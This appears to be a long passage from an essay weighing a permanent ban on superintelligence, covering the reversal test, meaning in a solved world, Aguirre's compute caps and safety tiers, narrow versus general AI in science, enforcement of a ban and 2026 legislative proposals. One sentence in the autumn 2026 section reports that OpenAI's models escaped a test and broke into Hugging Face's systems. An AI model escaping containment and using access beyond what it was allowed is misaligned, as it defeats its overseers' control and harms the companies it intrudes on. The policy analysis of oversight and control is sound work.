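Opponents have a better answer in the size of the change. In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less decisive for very large changes. Someone who would like AI to be somewhat better than it is, but never superintelligent, is claiming that the best level lies somewhere between the two, not that the present level is ideal. Because that range is enormous, the claim is not suspicious. Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed a way to meet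 its burden of proof.

Bostrom and Ord have a second version of their reversal test for people who worry about transition costs. In it, poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and everyone takes a gene therapy that restores their intelligence. Years later the poison disappears, and people start to become cleverer than they were before it. If nobody would add more poison to stop this, the therapy would have been worth taking even without the poison.

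Suppose instead that when the poison struck, governments handed the economy and the courts to an aligned superintelligence, which ran them better than people ever had. Then the poison disappeared and people recovered. Those who would leave the machine in charge have no consistent reason to object to building it now. Others would want people to take back control, even though the results would be worse. Status quo bias can't explain their choice, because the status quo here is rule by the machine. They value governing themselves, a concern that hardly arises in Bostrom and Ord's example, where people become cleverer and remain in charge.

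### Purpose in a solved world

Joy's main fear was extinction, and a safe superintelligence would remove most of it. But he also doubted whether the promised benefits were worth having. He wanted humanity to relinquish the most dangerous technologies by limiting its pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and he wrote that near immortality was "certainly not the only possible utopian dream". The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), whose vision of merging with machines had alarmed Joy, replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. That reply leaves open whether people should want the technology.

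In *Enough* (2003), the environmentalist Bill McKibben makes meaning the central issue. He warns that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology could carry people over a threshold beyond which they risk losing all meaning. He imagines a 16-year-old girl, genetically engineered before birth, who feels happy without knowing why. She can't tell whether she is falling in love or an artificial chromosome is increasing her serotonin production. He called these "the most anti-choice technologies anyone's ever thought of", a line quoted in *Enough Already*, a hostile review in *Reason*.

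McKibben returned to AI twenty years later in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, after capable chatbots had arrived. His worry about the girl applies easily to AI. Someone who had chosen a career and a spouse on a superintelligence's excellent advice might wonder how much of their life was their own. But everyone's character already comes from genes and parents they didn't choose. A critic in Leonardo Digital Reviews found no convincing evidence that engineered people would stop experiencing life as surprising and mysterious. The critic also notes that McKibben accepts some innovations, including gene therapies that patients don't pass on to their children, so he has to explain why meaning would vanish at one point and not another.

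In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life a point in a "post-instrumental" world, where human effort has no practical use. In a review of the same name, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of jobs, which a culture of leisure, art and conversation could largely make up for. Deep redundancy is the loss of any reason to make an effort, even to improve oneself. For example, tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept, and brain editing could replace study.

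Scott Alexander's *Book Review* describes how Bostrom's book answers people with increasingly strict standards for a good life. Anyone content with pleasure could have unlimited amounts of it. Those who consider that cheating could spend their time appreciating great art or the elegance of completed science. Those who need a chance of failure could climb Everest on foot, as people do now even though helicopters exist. If they also need to make a difference to somebody, a friend could vow to be sad unless they reached the summit. Alexander finds this idea gimmicky. For people who reject even that, the book suggests ritual, since no machine can fulfil a grandmother's wish that her grandchild remember her.

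Alexander doubts that all of this would survive real omniscience. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would lift next year, weightlifting would hardly be a sport. He prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the superintelligence never intervenes, so that a climber who falls really dies. Somebody would still have to decide whether the superintelligence should rescue a dying climber who had changed their mind.

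A deeper dispute is whether a life must do some good to be meaningful. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, it must, so life in a solved world would lack something important. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton thinks Bostrom shows that this view is plausible but doesn't defend it against rival views or explain how to weigh lost meaning against the new pleasures.

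A nurse whose work matters to her because it helps people would lose a real sense of purpose. But nobody would keep patients ill to give nurses a purpose, and a permanent ban meant to preserve meaning would do something similar on a far larger scale. The objection is a better argument for a superintelligence that ends disease and then leaves a lot for people to do.

### Human nature and religion

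The philosopher Hans Jonas had a more general reason for refusing some technologies. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he proposed that the effects of people's actions should be compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. Modern technology lets one generation change the conditions of life for all later ones, so he thought people should give a bad forecast more weight than a good one. Jonas would permit a gamble with humanity's existence or essence to avert a supreme evil, but not to achieve a supreme good, because people can live without the good.

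Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery depends on whether superintelligence would avert an evil or bring an improvement. Building it might avert an evil if ageing is a disease that kills everyone, but if ageing is part of genuine human life, curing it is an improvement, and Jonas's rule forbids gambling for improvements. Jonas, who late in life called mortality a blessing as well as a burden, would presumably have refused the gamble. His rule supports never building even a safe superintelligence if governing their own affairs is part of what makes people's lives genuinely human. But the rule doesn't specify which parts of human life are essential, and people who lived before farming or writing might have thought much of modern life violated it.

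Religious leaders have mostly asked for AI to be controlled rather than banned. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV demanded that governments and technology leaders "disarm" AI before it weakens relationships, critical thinking and peace. According to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, he warned that AI could deepen inequality and concentrate power unless ethical oversight guided it. That condition would allow AI that is properly supervised.

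*Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 Vatican document, bases human worth on creation in God's image, not on ability. On this view, a machine that outperformed everyone would not diminish anyone's dignity, which is some comfort to people who fear being useless. The document also warns against putting an artefact in God's place. In a 2019 statement, evangelical leaders convened by the Southern Baptists' public policy arm rejected any use of technology to usurp the dominion that God entrusted to humanity alone. This permanently prohibits a machine that rules over people, but not necessarily a powerful one that works for them.

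### Permission

A secular government can't ban a technology just because it offends a religion. But superintelligence would change the lives of believers and everyone else who has never agreed to it. The risk of death raises its own problem of consent, but even without that risk, a few companies would be remaking how everybody works, learns and governs themselves.

Companies have often changed the world without asking, and the usual defence of this may not cover superintelligence. The defence is that customers choose each product for themselves and that laws can correct the results later. Someone who dislikes smartphones can mostly avoid them, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, a person who never used superintelligence would still live in an economy and under a state that it had transformed, and later voters might be unable to correct the results.

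A transhumanist can answer that a ban also imposes a way of life, since people who are sick or curious can't opt out of a world without superintelligence. An aligned system might satisfy more people than a ban would by protecting communities that wanted to live without it, much as the United States accommodates the Amish, but those communities would depend on a promise they couldn't enforce.

Imposing a ban also differs from imposing a superintelligence because people could lift a ban but might never be able to undo a launch. This is a strong reason to refuse a launch until there is broad agreement. It doesn't justify a ban that nobody may ever lift, because people born in 2100 would have had no more say in that ban than today's public has in AI companies' plans.

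## Whether narrower AI could deliver the benefits

How much humanity would lose under a permanent ban on AGI depends on what other AI could still do. Bostrom's basic case for haste assumes that people will go on dying at today's rate without superintelligence, and the longtermist case assumes that other dangers will stay roughly as they are. If specialised AI could cure most diseases and make pandemics and wars less likely, humanity would give up much less by never building AGI, but if it can't, supporters of a ban have to accept the full loss.

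### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, makes a detailed case for narrower AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine three properties:

- autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks with little human oversight
- generality, the ability to do many kinds of task, including ones nobody trained the system for
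- intelligence, which he counts as strong when a system matches human experts at what it does best

Aguirre uses "full" AGI to mean a system that matches or exceeds top experts in nearly all cognitive work, a higher bar than most definitions set. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which lacks at least one of the three properties or keeps it under firm control. DeepMind's AlphaFold is extremely capable at predicting the shapes of proteins but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Tools can still hurt people, and Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

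Aguirre thinks people could combine such tools into larger systems, as long as humans made the important decisions and the developer guaranteed limits on what the system did on its own. He defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure plus a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can prove such things about short programs today, and he hopes AI will help them do the same for much longer ones.

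Aguirre concedes that cures will take longer with narrower AI. He argues that waiting is still better, because almost everyone will get the benefits once somebody can build AGI safely. That holds only if the wait is short, since most people now alive would die during a wait of 50 years.

His ban is conditional, since he leaves open building AGI later. Stop AI's ban would remove far more, because it would require destroying every general model at GPT-4's level or above, which would leave science with little except narrow systems.

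### Limits on computing, liability and safety tiers

Aguirre would set two caps on computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). No AI output could depend on more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, including training, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of that, so a specialised model could use about five million times as much computation as AlphaFold and stay within the cap on total computation. If a company trained a small model on a large model's answers, the small model's total would include the large model's training.

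Enforcement would rely on chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and they could add security features like those that lock a stolen phone. These features could block connections to unapproved chips, which would limit the size of a cluster, or disable a chip unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. They could also show roughly where a chip is. If it answers a signed message within a thousandth of a second, it must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

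The US government would first ask companies to stop training runs above the cap. Within about a year, it would require them to register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and require chip makers to add the security features. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other chip-making countries, overseen by an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

That agency would probably have to lower the caps often. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, in five years 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to achieve what takes 10²⁷ now. The effect of the speed cap also varies greatly between models. He estimates that it would let a model like GPT-4 process text at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, but would limit a model that reasons at length, as OpenAI's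 o3 did, to about human speed.

Aguirre expects the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence but not necessarily to prevent AGI, so he relies on liability and licensing for that. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would pay for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody could prove negligence, and executives could face prosecution in the worst cases. A company could avoid these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, provably safe or far below the caps. Liability might deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it, but nobody could sue after human extinction, and Aguirre accepts that regulators would eventually have to take over. He proposes five tiers of regulation, which use the term "safety case" for a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

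| Tier | Systems | Required before training | Required before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
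| RT-4 | Above either cap | Forbidden until countries agree to raise the cap | Forbidden until countries agree to raise the cap |

### Specialised and general AI in science

Weather forecasting provides some of the best evidence for specialised AI. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext only predicts weather. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, its five-day forecasts of storms' positions were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the US government's main physics-based model, according to Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*. WeatherNext's three-day forecasts are now about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September WeatherNext had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's own forecasts of storm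 tracks by up to 30% at five days, but had only matched them on intensity.

All this takes very little computing. ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026) notes that one chip can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute. The same article puts deaths from tropical cyclones at more than 700,000 over the past 50 years. That is about 14,000 a year, roughly the number of people who die of all causes worldwide every two hours, so even perfect cyclone forecasts would hardly affect Bostrom's argument, though advances in medicine would.

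In medical research, general models have started to do work that used to need specialised ones. OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that would attach to five targets, some involved in cancer and immune disease. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates tested in a laboratory, or about 11%, bound to their targets. GPT-6.2 designed only the proteins' shapes. A specialised model worked out their amino acid sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, but these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates before testing.

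In computer tests, OpenAI's models did better than specialised ones at two protein tasks but much worse at a third. An internal OpenAI model succeeded in 43.7% of attempts to build a protein around a given feature, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 was also much better than a specialised model at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins (about 93% against 50%), according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. But the internal model scored 0.38 out of 1 at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, while the specialised model scored 0.93. OpenAI's head of life sciences research told Nature that key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

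General models have been more impressive in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The following month, according to The Quantum Insider, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run.

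These results count against a ban that would leave only narrow systems. They count less against Aguirre's position, which would allow a general and highly intelligent system if it were passive. A mathematical oracle might fit his rules well, because a computer can check its proofs line by line, so no one has to trust the oracle itself. The protein experiment also resembles the combined systems he favours. Nothing in it suggests that biologists couldn't fill the general model's role, though they would be slower.

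A ban on general models would also slow the development of specialised ones, because general models can help build them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model, which is general, excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools.

### From a discovery to a treatment

A protein that binds to its target must still be developed into a medicine. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) notes that developing a drug can take up to 15 years. By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. In its final trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline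 tracker* (2026). Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics simulations, and their head of research dislikes calling it an AI drug. They identified the compound in 2020, about seven years before the expected decision.

Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, fits the label better because AI picked both the target in the body and the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. A larger trial, which will treat about 320 patients for a year, began in September 2026. Its main results are due around October 2029.

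By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of clinical trials, 33% of those pass the second, and 25% to 30% of those pass the third, so roughly 6% pass all three. Bilodeau reports that AI-designed drugs do better than others in the first phase but may lose that advantage later. If AI raised the first-phase pass rate to 90% and changed nothing else, about 8% of drugs would pass all three.

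A drug designed by a superintelligence would still need trials, and a year-long treatment would still take at least a year to test. The superintelligence's main advantage might be that fewer of its drugs fail. Suppose trials of an anti-ageing drug last eight years, and researchers with narrow tools must test three drugs to find one that works, while a superintelligence needs to test only one. The superintelligence saves 16 years if the researchers test their drugs one after another, but almost no trial time if they can afford to test all three at once. It might still have found the drug much sooner.

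### What better medicine would do to the case for haste

Bostrom argues for haste, but he points out that effective anti-ageing medicine developed without AGI would be a reason to wait much longer. He imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then mean five years at the present death rate and 45 at a tenth of it, which is equivalent to about nine and a half years of waiting today.

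The table applies his basic model, without discounting, to a risk that falls by 10% a year. It assumes that the death rate changes immediately and that a successful launch still gives people 1,400 years on average.

| Yearly death rate without AGI | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk | Risk at launch after a 50% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
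| Doubles | 99% | launch at once | 4.3 years | 32% |
| Stays the same | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Falls by half | 94% | 6.6 years | 15.3 years | 10% |
| Falls by 90% | 71% | 23.6 years | 32.3 years | 1.7% |

Better medicine therefore changes the best launch date far more than it changes the choice between launching AGI now and never launching it. If medicine cut the death rate by 90%, people would live 400 years on average without AGI. The prospect of another thousand years of life would still justify a large gamble on AGI if they had only one chance to take it. But they could wait three decades for a much safer launch, and more than nine in ten of them would live to see it.

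If ordinary medicine achieved all the life extension that Bostrom expects from AGI, longer life would give people no reason to launch it. He notes that a launch could still eventually be worthwhile because life afterwards might be better. He also finds that if people discount the future by 3% a year, lower mortality lengthens the pause just before deployment only moderately. When the discount rate is added to the death rate, a fall in mortality from 2.5% to 0.07% reduces the total only from 5.5% to about 3.1%, and most of the safety progress comes early in the pause anyway.

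No treatment in the clinic comes close to cutting an adult's risk of death by 90%. That risk roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so halving it would be like making everyone eight years younger, and cutting it by 90% would be like making them 27 years younger. Insilico Medicine (2026) says its drug rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six ageing clocks, which are tests that estimate how far a body has aged. That is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the drug makes people live longer. Bostrom thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if AGI is still decades away. A long ban would provide those decades, but anyone who supported one for this reason would be counting on medicine that doesn't exist yet.

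He also thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. Specialised AI could help people make new bioweapons or run swarms of autonomous drones. Aguirre shares some of this worry and would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive. He also hopes that AI tools could rewrite vulnerable software in provably secure forms and help hostile groups reach agreements.

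Longtermists need more from such tools than people alive today do. If the tools cut the background risk from 0.1% a year to 0.01%, humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years without AGI would rise from 37% to 90%, but its chance of surviving 10,000 years would be only 37%. To make a permanent ban acceptable to a longtermist, narrower AI would have to keep lowering the risk, or help people settle other star systems before a catastrophe wiped them out.

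### Whether tools can stay tools

Aguirre admits in a footnote that pushing hard on one of his three properties tends to increase the others. A reliable self-driving car, for example, needs a broad understanding of the world, even though driving sounds like a narrow task. It may also be difficult to build a general, highly capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A short program can turn a chatbot into a simple agent by repeatedly prompting it for the next step, carrying out that step and sending back the result.

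His rules cover this trick by counting a system as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it perform long tasks, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. By this standard, many of today's leading products are no longer tools. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman thinks may qualify as AGI, for analysing scientific data, but also for filling in online forms and autonomously installing and testing software. Astra would probably fall into tier RT-3, which requires guarantees that nobody knows how to provide. When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, he was mostly asking companies not to build such systems. Now governments would have to take them away from people who use them, which he warned would be exceedingly difficult.

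Developers could try to keep a general system passive by training it without much ability to plan, or by making it refuse questions about what to do. Either restriction would make it less useful. A system that can't plan ahead would design year-long experiments poorly, and customers would have reason to prefer a competitor's system that can. Developers would also have to keep control of the system for the restrictions to last, since anyone with a copy could retrain it.

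Narrow systems are much easier to keep as tools than general ones. Running WeatherNext in a loop can't turn it into an agent that does office work, because it has learned only about weather. A regulator could check that by looking at its training data, whereas keeping a general model passive would mean monitoring what its users connected it to. But the recent proofs and protein designs suggest that science would lose a good deal if it had only narrow systems.

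## Whether a permanent ban could be enforced, and at what cost

Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would take much more surveillance than keeping a general model passive, which would require monitoring the model's users. Inspectors can look for anthrax or plutonium, but superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so they would have to control what could be used to build it: chips, large training runs, research that makes training cheaper, and models that people already have. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI describes in detail how governments might do this under a conditional ban that could last for decades. A permanent ban would need much the same controls indefinitely.

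### What a ban would have to control

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AGI to find. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory they use. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Governments would have 120 days to move existing clusters into declared data centres if the clusters had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and continue running today's models. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

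The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

That margin depends on training methods staying as they are. In recent years, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. After five more years at that pace, 16 chips could match the results of today's 10²⁴-operation training run in three days, and after ten years a single chip could do it in under five hours. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent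 to about two years of ordinary progress.

Governments would therefore have to stop some research as well. The agreement would restrict work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread a training run over many small sites, while allowing research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in some companies. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a new approach might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

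If the restrictions worked fairly well and slowed progress to a factor of three each decade, a tenth of its present rate, one chip would be enough in a century instead of ten years. That would be plenty of time for a conditional ban to serve its purpose, but a permanent ban would have to stop progress almost completely.

Existing models are even harder to control. By mid-2025, developers had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP each to train between 50 and 100 models, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those copies, so the agreement would only forbid retraining them on a large scale. Someone who stole a company's best model would not need to train one, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

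In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues didn't think running existing models could do much to bring about superintelligence. They warned that governments that waited until AI could do a substantial part of AI research would have to control how people used models, with more invasive inspections. That point may already have come. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. If that point has come, a ban that started now would need stricter controls than the draft contains.

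### Enforcement between countries

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They propose an international agreement overseen by an executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips. Governments would respond to a forbidden project with sanctions first and, as a last resort, with sabotage or air strikes on data centres. They cite precedents including the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

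Enforcement would be weakest against China and the United States, the two countries most able to cheat. The council decides by consensus, even on whether to inspect a suspicious site, so either government could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the agreement promises asylum. Bombing a data centre in either country would also risk nuclear war.

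A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no reason to cheat on a ban, but it would have a strong reason if its scientists said they had secretly solved alignment. As alignment research advances, more scientists may come to believe they have solved it.

### How long a ban could last

The chance that a ban fails accumulates over the years, just as the chance of losing control of a superintelligence does. A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year would probably not last a century. For even odds of lasting 1,000 years, it would need a yearly chance of failure below one in 1,400. The table uses invented rates to show the odds for a ban whose yearly chance of failure stays at 1%, one that gets stronger with time, and one that gets weaker as computers and methods improve.

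| Yearly chance that the ban fails | Lasts 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% at first, falling by a twentieth each year | 88% | 83% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% at first, rising by 3% of itself each year | 76% | 32% | 0.2% | 0% |

The three cases differ little over 20 years, so someone who wants a short conditional ban doesn't need to know which is right. A permanent ban has a reasonable chance only in the second case. Treaties offer little reassurance, because "unlimited duration" seldom means forever. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most of their medium-range nuclear missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019 and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer comply.

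These odds also weaken the longtermist objection to a ban, which depends on the ban never ending. Critics can argue that a ban is unenforceable or that it would last forever, but evidence for either claim weakens the other.

A conditional ban might end because researchers had met its conditions, but a permanent ban ends only when people change their minds about it or somebody breaks it. A secret project that broke the ban, working in a hurry with no outside checks, may be the most dangerous way to build superintelligence.

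### Whether prohibitions grow stronger

Human cloning is the most encouraging precedent. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning. A religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof, and nobody has confirmed a case since. Chinese researchers have cloned monkeys, so the technical obstacles are probably smaller than they were. But almost 30 years without a breach is limited evidence, because a ban with a 1% yearly chance of failure would last that long about 74% of the time, and one with a 3% chance about 40% of the time.

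The rule against creating children from gene-edited embryos has failed once. A European convention prohibited such changes in 1997, and scientists in most other countries also avoided them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, a court sent him to prison for three years, and China tightened its laws. The breach seems to have strengthened the rule for a while, but by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing, which suggests that the taboo weakens as the technique gets safer.

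The ban on biological weapons shows that a country can secretly violate a treaty on a large scale. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its programme, the largest in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but Moscow didn't admit the cause until 1992. The convention had no inspectors. It helped create a norm against such weapons, which hardly any government now defends in public, but the norm did not stop the Soviet programme.

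Inspections improve enforcement but don't guarantee it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs.

Humanity survived all these breaches, but it might not survive one unsafe superintelligence. The temptation to build one is also much greater. A cloned child gives a government no military advantage and a company little profit, whereas superintelligence could provide both, along with cures for people who are dying. A norm against it would have to withstand that pressure every year, including in wartime.

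### Surveillance and other costs

Bostrom, whose calculations often favour a short pause, warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that pauses can go wrong. A pause that starts too early may achieve so little that people refuse to pause again when it would help. Careful developers may obey while reckless ones catch up. Chips may accumulate during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when training resumes. Governments may keep the powers they acquired, and a pause meant to be short may never end.

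Some of these problems matter less for a permanent ban. Accumulated chips don't matter if training never resumes, and supporters want the ban to last forever. But a permanent ban may collapse after decades of hardware improvements, and AI capabilities would then make a large leap. The MIRI draft would let the council cap yearly chip production to limit this danger.

The danger of lasting government powers grows with the length of the ban, as Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been harmless or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials. Laws alone would not have saved civilisation, because a few people among billions would want to use such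 a bomb.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless preventive policing and global governance become much better. In the most extreme version of this policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to check. Bostrom argued that if the hypothesis is true, surveillance that would otherwise be intolerable might be necessary for survival. He didn't claim that the hypothesis is true or call for building such a system.

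If anyone could train a superintelligence at home, it would be a black ball of this kind, and Max More's fear that only an authoritarian world government could enforce a ban would be reasonable. That fear fits the present poorly, because governments can watch a few chip makers and large data centres without watching everybody. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

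Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training. They argue that racing carries a greater risk of tyranny, since between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This is a good answer for the first few decades. If a home computer could then do the training, governments would have to choose between searching people's homes and letting the ban lapse. A conditional ban might have served its purpose by then, but governments enforcing a permanent one would eventually face that choice unless research had almost stopped.

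Even a lightly policed ban would take away researchers' freedom to publish or pursue some ideas. The United States has a precedent for this in its law on atomic weapons, which since 1946 has treated certain information as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Politicians took up these questions after accidents over the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 8, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage national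 security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. The bill would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help somebody build superintelligence.

That definition is narrower than most, because a brilliant system that nobody could use against the state would be legal. It is also difficult to apply, because the surest proof that a system can defeat the authorities would come only after it had done so. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members rarely become law, and according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much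 further than its second reading, scheduled for November 13. The published accounts of the bill do not specify when or how the prohibition would end.

The campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill and has shown a separate one to members of the US Congress from both parties. Andrea Miotti, who runs the group, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the American draft would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue for defence and economic competitiveness. Miotti wants the United States to seek agreements with other countries and to deter those that try to build superintelligence anyway. The essay does not specify what would end the ban.

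Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a conditional pause on other advanced AI. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A new federal regulator would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

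That last duty could apply immediately. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence broadly enough to include AGI, and extends the definition to any system that people can easily modify to meet it. If Greg Brockman is right that Astra may qualify as AGI, the law might require OpenAI to destroy a product already on sale. The press release, however, refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence, so the final wording will matter a great deal.

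In March 2026, Sanders had proposed a more conditional moratorium on building data centres. Gizmodo reported that it would end when Congress passed laws that, among other things, required government approval of AI systems before release and protected against job losses. Congress could pass such laws even if no one had solved alignment.

Amodei wants to slow AI down without stopping it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He believes researchers can learn enough from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His September plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

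In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation to support this and called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If five successive models each waited 90 days, the total delay would be about 15 months. A company that met these conditions could carry on, and Amodei gives no date on which the rules would expire.

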